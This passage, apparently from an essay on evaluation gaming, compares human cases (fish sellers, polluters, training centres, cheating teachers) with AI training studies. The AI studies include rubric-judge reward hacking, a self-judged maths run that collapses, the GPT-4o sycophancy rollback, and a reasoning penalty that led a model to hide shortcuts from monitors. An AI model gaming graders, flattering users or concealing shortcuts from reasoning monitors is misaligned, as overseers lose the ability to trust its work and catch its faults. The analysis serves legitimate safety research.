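Sellers also found ways to get through an inspection. Some hid the hake in a cooler, and others put it on ice and claimed it was from August, before the ban, which inspectors were much less likely to punish. Both tricks were unusual at the start of the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of them, and after a fourth visit virtually all did. These percentages exaggerate how far the tricks spread, because sellers who stopped selling hake dropped out of the count. Over the whole period after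 inspections began, 7.2% of sellers in inspected circuits offered "frozen" hake and 3.2% offered hidden hake.

The researchers explain the timing with a break-even point much like Steinhardt's. If a sale is worth v, hiding the fish costs c and hiding prevents a fine with probability g, then hiding can pay only when

g > c/v

In their simulation, a typical sale is worth 1 and hiding costs 0.1, so g has to exceed 10% for hiding to be worthwhile. They assume that g is 1% after four visits, 8% after five, 35% after six and 62% after seven. Hiding therefore starts abruptly after six visits, but only because they assumed that g rises so steeply. The real sellers took up the tricks over several weeks.

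Many of the US Environmental Protection Agency's monitoring sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and the agency publishes the schedule, so polluters can tell in advance when they will be monitored. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle levels were 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and nearly vanished when the same county's air had been good. It also disappeared when a monitor closed, and sites with daily monitoring had no gap.

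Local governments may have been involved in some of this, since they risk penalties if their county breaks the limit. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on monitored days than on unmonitored days.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) also linked predictable, intermittent monitoring to underreported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), soot was about 9% higher when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, but it was also about 4% higher when daily monitors went down. A published calendar cannot explain the 4% increase, so part of the 9% increase may have other causes.

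### Job-training centres and the 90-day rule

The rules in air monitoring stayed much the same for years, but Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe a longer contest in which the evaluator kept changing the rules. From 1982, a federal programme paid more than 620 local centres to train disadvantaged Americans for work, and gave modest budget increases to centres with good results. The main measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their file.

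Under an earlier programme, some centres had kept trainees enrolled for two or three years after last contact, which avoided recording them as failures. The Department of Labor now required centres to close a file after 90 days without training. Centres learned to choose the closing date within those 90 days. On average, they closed a trainee's file on the last day of training if the trainee had a job, as soon as the trainee found work if not, and on day 90 if the trainee was still unemployed. If centres had been required to report on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20% lower, so a reported 65% would have been 52%.

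Centres also chose when to report trainees who had not found work. Centres well above their annual target, or too far below to reach it, tended to close these trainees' files before the year ended, while those just above the target tended to hold them over to the next year. The centres that did this most also produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings, which suggests that gaming used up resources meant for training.

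In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a file closed. Of 11 administrators who later answered questions about the change, nine said their staff had begun to follow trainees through those months. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on. Some of this help was probably useful, but all the administrators said that contact stopped after the third month, when the measurement period ended.

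Gaming of this kind is usually hard to observe. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose detecting it indirectly, by checking whether the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal falls once the measure takes effect. They found evidence of this in a public-sector organisation. A developer could similarly check whether a judge's scores correlate less closely with independently assessed quality after training on those scores begins.

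### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Unlike keeping a file open for another month, changing a pupil's answers was against the rules. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt searched for this kind of cheating in test results from Chicago's public elementary schools from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and sank the next, and whose answers also contained unlikely patterns, such as many pupils giving identical answers to a run of hard questions. They estimate that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year.

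A retest in 2002 confirmed that the method worked. Classes identified as likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading over the previous year, twice the city average. They lost 16.2 of those points when they took another test a few weeks later under controlled conditions. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns kept their gains.

In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and requiring pupils in some grades to pass the tests to move up. On the strict definition of cheating used to measure the effects of these policies, the average rate on a given subject test was 1.1%. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65 points. Classes one standard deviation above average showed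 no significant change. Cheating therefore increased where teachers had most to gain from it, but the great majority of weak classes still showed no sign of it.

The cheating also showed little sign of being organised. According to The Chicago Reporter, it typically turned up in only one classroom in a school. Jacob and Levitt did find that cheating in one class was somewhat more likely when other classes in the school cheated, so it is possible that a few principals or test coordinators arranged it. The Volkswagen scandal, which Zou mentions, is a clearer case of organised deception. The company's engineers programmed diesel cars to control emissions properly during official tests but not in ordinary driving.

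### Predictability, penalties, shared knowledge and norms

The Chilean trial is the best evidence that predictability speeds up gaming, because the researchers assigned the schedules at random. The other cases fit this pattern. Teachers had to infer from past papers what a test would cover, which took them a year or more, while a factory manager with the EPA's calendar could respond on the first monitored day. Unpredictable timing does not stop every trick, though, because a seller can keep fish in a cooler every day, whenever the inspector comes.

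Penalties seem to affect how many people game an evaluation more than how quickly they learn to do it. Timing a trainee's exit was legal, and it was common enough to shift the average employment rate by a fifth. Altering answers could cost a teacher their job, and most teachers apparently never did it. Practical difficulty mattered too. Cheating was 0.7 percentage points more common when teachers supervised their own pupils, and cheating on a given test was 0.8 points less common in classes that combined two grades, where two different tests took place at once.

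People also learn from one another, so a trick can spread beyond those who have met the evaluator. In Chilean markets without inspections, about 4% of sellers hid hake or passed it off as frozen if the market was within 10 kilometres of an inspected circuit, and none did in markets further away. Heavy penalties may slow gaming partly by keeping people from sharing what they know. Teachers who altered answers, for example, could hardly tell their colleagues how they did it.

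None of these studies measured professional norms, so their influence is harder to establish. Many Chicago teachers may have thought it wrong to change a child's answers, but fear of dismissal would also explain why they didn't. Jacob and Levitt's method missed most moderate cheating when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves, so the true rate of cheating may also be well above 5%.

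### One policy in place of many people

A trained model's behaviour could change more suddenly than that of a staff of teachers, because a developer may run thousands of copies of one policy, and they would all switch together. People start gaming at different times because they differ in knowledge, nerve and scruples. Even if each teacher in a city switched overnight from honest marking to cheating, the citywide rate could rise smoothly for years. If every Chicago classroom had had the same teacher, the cheating rate might have been close to zero or very high, instead of 5%.

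Jacob and Levitt's results also suggest that cheating in a classroom tends to extend across subjects. A class that cheated on one other subject test was about 10 percentage points more likely to cheat on a given test, and one that cheated on all three others was more than 60 points more likely. This shows that averages over many people can hide much broader changes in a few of them. It does not show that a cheating teacher would also cheat at unrelated tasks, because the subjects shared the same format and the same pressures.

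A model's copies also share whatever training has taught the policy, without having to communicate it to one another. A teacher brings values from family, colleagues and earlier jobs, and a school board's test results do not directly change them. But whatever serves as norms in a model is in the same network that training adjusts. If rewards weaken the model's tendency to avoid deception, they weaken it in every copy.

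Schools can also lose their skill at a particular test. The Chicago and Chilean studies provide little evidence on this, but pupils in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied had lost much of their advantage on the old test within four years. By contrast, the programming model that Beigi and colleagues retrained on accurate tests could still explain the old loopholes, and soon exploited them again when the faulty tests returned. A model could therefore relapse faster than a school when a flaw returns.

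Other differences favour gradual change. A fish seller can hear about a trick in the evening and use it the next morning, and the sellers who kept selling hake had nearly all changed their methods after about four visits. The patterns that Lyu and colleagues studied took hold only after a few hundred rewards, because each update changed the policy slightly. A training run can supply that many rewards very quickly, so the change may still look sudden on a calendar, but checkpoints saved along the way would show it growing. (A model that reasons about its grader while answering is more like the fish seller, since it can change its approach within a single task.)

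People also have more to fear than models. A teacher who cheats risks a career, whereas a model that fails to deceive its grader usually just gets a low score. As with Steinhardt's ratings, a heavier penalty delays deception but makes the eventual switch to it more abrupt. A model under mild penalties should start earlier, with many clumsy attempts, then improve. Effort matters too. Tracking trainees for 90 days took staff time, so a centre had reason to ignore small opportunities. A model doesn't tire and can pursue even minor ones, so its gaming would grow gradually and might go further in the end.

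The evidence from people has a more basic limit, because hardly any of it concerns differences in ability. The people in these studies already understood what teachers, inspectors and officials were, and could deceive them. Only their information about a particular evaluator, or the reward for pleasing that evaluator, changed. The threshold claim is about what happens when capability increases, so the closest human test would compare people of different ability facing the same evaluator.

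In the one crude comparison of this kind in the Chicago data, cheating was slightly less common in schools whose teachers had, on average, attended better universities. Teachers there may have had less reason to cheat, although the analysis allowed for some differences between the schools' pupils. Better-educated teachers may also have been harder to catch. When Jacob and Levitt simulated changes to six answers for half a class, their method caught almost 60% of cases when the changes formed an obvious block, but only 34% when they were scattered.

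## Whether better evaluators can keep pace

The threshold argument is most convincing when the evaluator stays the same while the model improves. In practice, developers retrain reward models, rewrite grading instructions and replace weak judges with stronger ones. Some researchers therefore expect evaluators to improve along with models, keeping predictable errors too rare to matter much.

This incremental reply has much in its favour. A policy that exploits a blind spot does so repeatedly, which gives developers many examples of the mistake. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Developers can also use the previous model, whose faults they have had months to study, to help check the next one. Davis, writing as Simplicia, made this last point in his debate with Wentworth. He argued that if developers avoid rewarding the wrong behaviour early on, their reasonably friendly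 early models can help them avoid it later, and that at the start they face gradient descent rather than a clever adversary.

Evaluators' errors don't all have to be fixed for this to work. A policy that aims to satisfy raters keeps some advantage as long as any predictable error remains, but training may never find an advantage that appears on only a few prompts in a thousand.

### Learning against repair

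Suppose evaluators misjudge 80 of every 1,000 prompts in ways that a model could in principle predict. In each generation of models, evaluators remove a share r of the remaining errors, and the model learns to predict a share a of the errors it could not predict before. After t generations, the number of errors that the model can exploit is

80 · (1 − r)^t · [1 − (1 − a)^t]

The part before the bracket is the number of errors left, and the bracket is the share of them that the model can predict.

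| Generation | Exploitable errors if evaluators remove 50% and the model learns 25% | Exploitable errors if evaluators remove 10% and the model learns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 36 |
| 2 | 9 | 49 |
| 3 | 6 | 51 |
| 6 | 1 | 42 |

With fast repair, the evaluators stay ahead of the model, which never has more than 10 errors to exploit. Slow repair soon leaves it able to exploit well over half of the original 80, and the number it can exploit then falls only gradually.

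Developers also give better models harder tasks, on which evaluators make new mistakes. If each generation adds 10 errors and evaluators remove a fraction r of all the errors, the total settles at 10/r, which is 20 when they remove half and 100 when they remove a tenth. No model can exploit more errors than that, however quickly it learns.

This race does not by itself produce a sudden failure. Suppose the repair rate fell overnight from 50% to 10%, perhaps because models began producing work that hardly anyone could check. The total would rise from 20 to 28 in the next generation, then to 35 and 42. Behaviour could still change abruptly if many of these errors reached the break-even point for deception at the same time, but developers would have had some time to notice the errors accumulating.

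The formula assumes that evaluators remove all errors at the same rate. It also doesn't account for the fact that policies tend to exploit a remaining gap when developers close another, as the programming models trained by Beigi and colleagues did. Cotra and Wentworth both give reasons to think that evaluators would remove errors unevenly and miss the most dangerous ones.

### Better raters as a new target

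Cotra considers several ways of improving Alex's evaluators and concludes that they would "change the nature of the game Alex plays" without ending it. In one, Alex answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, but people who know it is round grade Alex's honesty. Developers could repeat this at many levels, with sixth-graders grading answers given to third-graders, ninth-graders grading answers given to sixth-graders, and so on. They might hope Alex would learn to expect a better-informed grader every time and so always tell the truth.

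Cotra objects that Magma cannot go on supplying better-informed graders forever, and that Alex would know this. Alex could therefore act as if the best available people were grading every answer, and deceive only where those people would be fooled too. Better raters would then remove only the errors that well-informed people notice. Cotra makes a similar point about punishing cheating after the fact. Alex would learn to avoid cheating that people might uncover later, treating the score that stands after all corrections as its real reward.

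Evaluators might also get help finding errors. A developer could require Alex to justify its answers, or have models argue against each other in front of a human judge, a method called *debate*. Cotra expects justification to work well in mathematics, where a proof can be easy to check, but less well in fields such as policy and economics, where even careful studies leave much room for interpretation. The only systematic debate experiment she knew of in 2022 used people in place of models. Its conclusion was that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy.

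Cotra's objection is weaker when evaluators can draw on earlier models. To keep her scenario simple, she has Magma train Alex from scratch in one giant run, without using previous ones. She expects slower progress, with companies training and improving models over many years, though she thinks her argument would broadly carry over. With slower progress, each generation of evaluators could build on the last. But they would have to improve about as fast as the models' own knowledge grows, and they would eliminate the easy errors first.

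Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) adds that developers fix only the errors someone notices. He compares RLHF to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some faults and make the others fail silently. If nobody can notice 20 of the 80 errors in the example above, the model will eventually exploit all 20, no matter how fast evaluators remove the other 60. A commenter objected that Wentworth treats repair as either working or failing, when it could work to any degree.

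### A weak judge and a strong one

Experiments that change only the evaluator show how much a better one can help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports one such experiment, in which a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge decided which criteria the answer met. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A panel of three leading models that played no part in training then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

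On the untrained policy's medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%. This difference had large effects once training began. With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the policy's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across both subjects, the weak judge awarded about seven times as many unjustified credits as the strong one.

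True quality followed the same pattern. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. That policy might also have peaked in a longer run, but the stronger judge at least postponed any decline, as the incremental reply predicts. Both policies started from the same model, so capability alone does not determine how much a policy learns to game its evaluator.

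*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also finds that the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the strong judge made them less often. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim.

A better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. The strong judge still preferred the trained policy's answers when it graded with a rubric, while strong judges working without one preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. This resembles Wentworth's problem because nobody had written down the faults that grew worse, though here grading without a rubric was enough to expose them. The paper cites research on updating rubrics during training, according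 to which a rubric written in advance can miss faults that emerge only as the policy changes.

Developers can also limit the damage by stopping training in time, and they may not need a stronger judge to know when to stop. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability the policy assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Over training, it tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of theirs. The weak judge's scores kept rising until training ended or was about to end, so they didn't show when to stop. Since the method relies on the rubric, it presumably cannot detect faults that the rubric omits.

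### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model also served as the judge, so the judge changed during training. It was given each solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes".

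Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge worked about as well. So a model that got 30% of the problems right could supply the feedback for a model that got 90% right, which supports the claim that checking is easier than solving. The real gap between the two models is probably somewhat smaller, since the original model may have lost marks for not putting its answers in the required form.

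When Rentschler and Roberts trained the policy for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy began writing formulaic solutions that described the answer as the only logical conclusion or repeated it over and over, which seems to have exploited the judge's tendency to agree. With two other judges, accuracy had already started to fall during the shorter runs. The judge was also being trained during this longer run, so updating an evaluator alongside the policy does not ensure that it keeps pace.

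Using several judges did not prevent the collapse either. The researchers averaged the verdicts of four models, which made the reward rise more smoothly, but the policy still found empty patterns of reasoning that most judges accepted. Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Giving the judge a small number of correct answers worked much better. With correct answers for 10% of prompts, accuracy remained stable throughout the long run. With 1%, it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these examples anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

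The reward's logarithmic form may be another explanation, since the reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives that a solution is correct. Suppose the judge gives a convincing wrong solution 99% and an honest right one 95%. The wrong solution then scores about 0.04 points higher on an unchecked prompt. If a judge that knows the answer gives the wrong solution 0.1%, it loses about 6.9 points on a checked prompt. With 1% of prompts checked, the wrong solution gains an average of about 0.04 points from unchecked prompts and loses about 0.07 from checked ones, so solving the problem gets a higher average reward.

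Random checks of this kind are probably the best response to Wentworth, because they work on blind spots that nobody has noticed. Moya and colleagues also restored accuracy by independently checking a quarter of the accepted answers. But such checks require that someone can establish the truth for at least a few prompts, that those prompts resemble the rest, and that the policy can't tell which ones they are. The last condition was easy to meet here because only the judge saw the correct answers. Developers would have no true answers to show the judge for advice whose effects take decades to appear.

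### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI's checks failed to stop the release of a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but the company reversed it quickly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so obvious flattery was likely to be noticed soon.

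None of the formal checks before release caught the problem. The update combined the new reward for users' thumbs-up reactions with several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The company then tried the model on a small number of users and judged the results partly by the same kind of reaction. A test like this misses the same problems as the training signal, so the good results were weak evidence that the model had improved.

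OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. After withdrawing the update, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

This is how developers should learn according to the incremental reply, and the new tests should make the same failure less likely. But the correction came quickly because people disliked the flattery once they saw a lot of it. A milder version that users kept enjoying could have passed the same checks and stayed in place.

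### A penalty on written reasoning

Fixing errors can also damage the means of finding them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

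The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the beginning had become 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones would have quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

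A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, these words stayed about as common as before, so the penalty probably caused their decline. The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it does not show that the penalty also caused the increase in shortcuts.

The case closely resembles Wentworth's software company, because training suppressed the error messages along with some of the errors. A mistake like this lowers the repair rate, since developers often discover exploits by reading a model's written reasoning. Google could detect the change because it had a second measure, based on the solutions rather than the reasoning. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write while reasoning.
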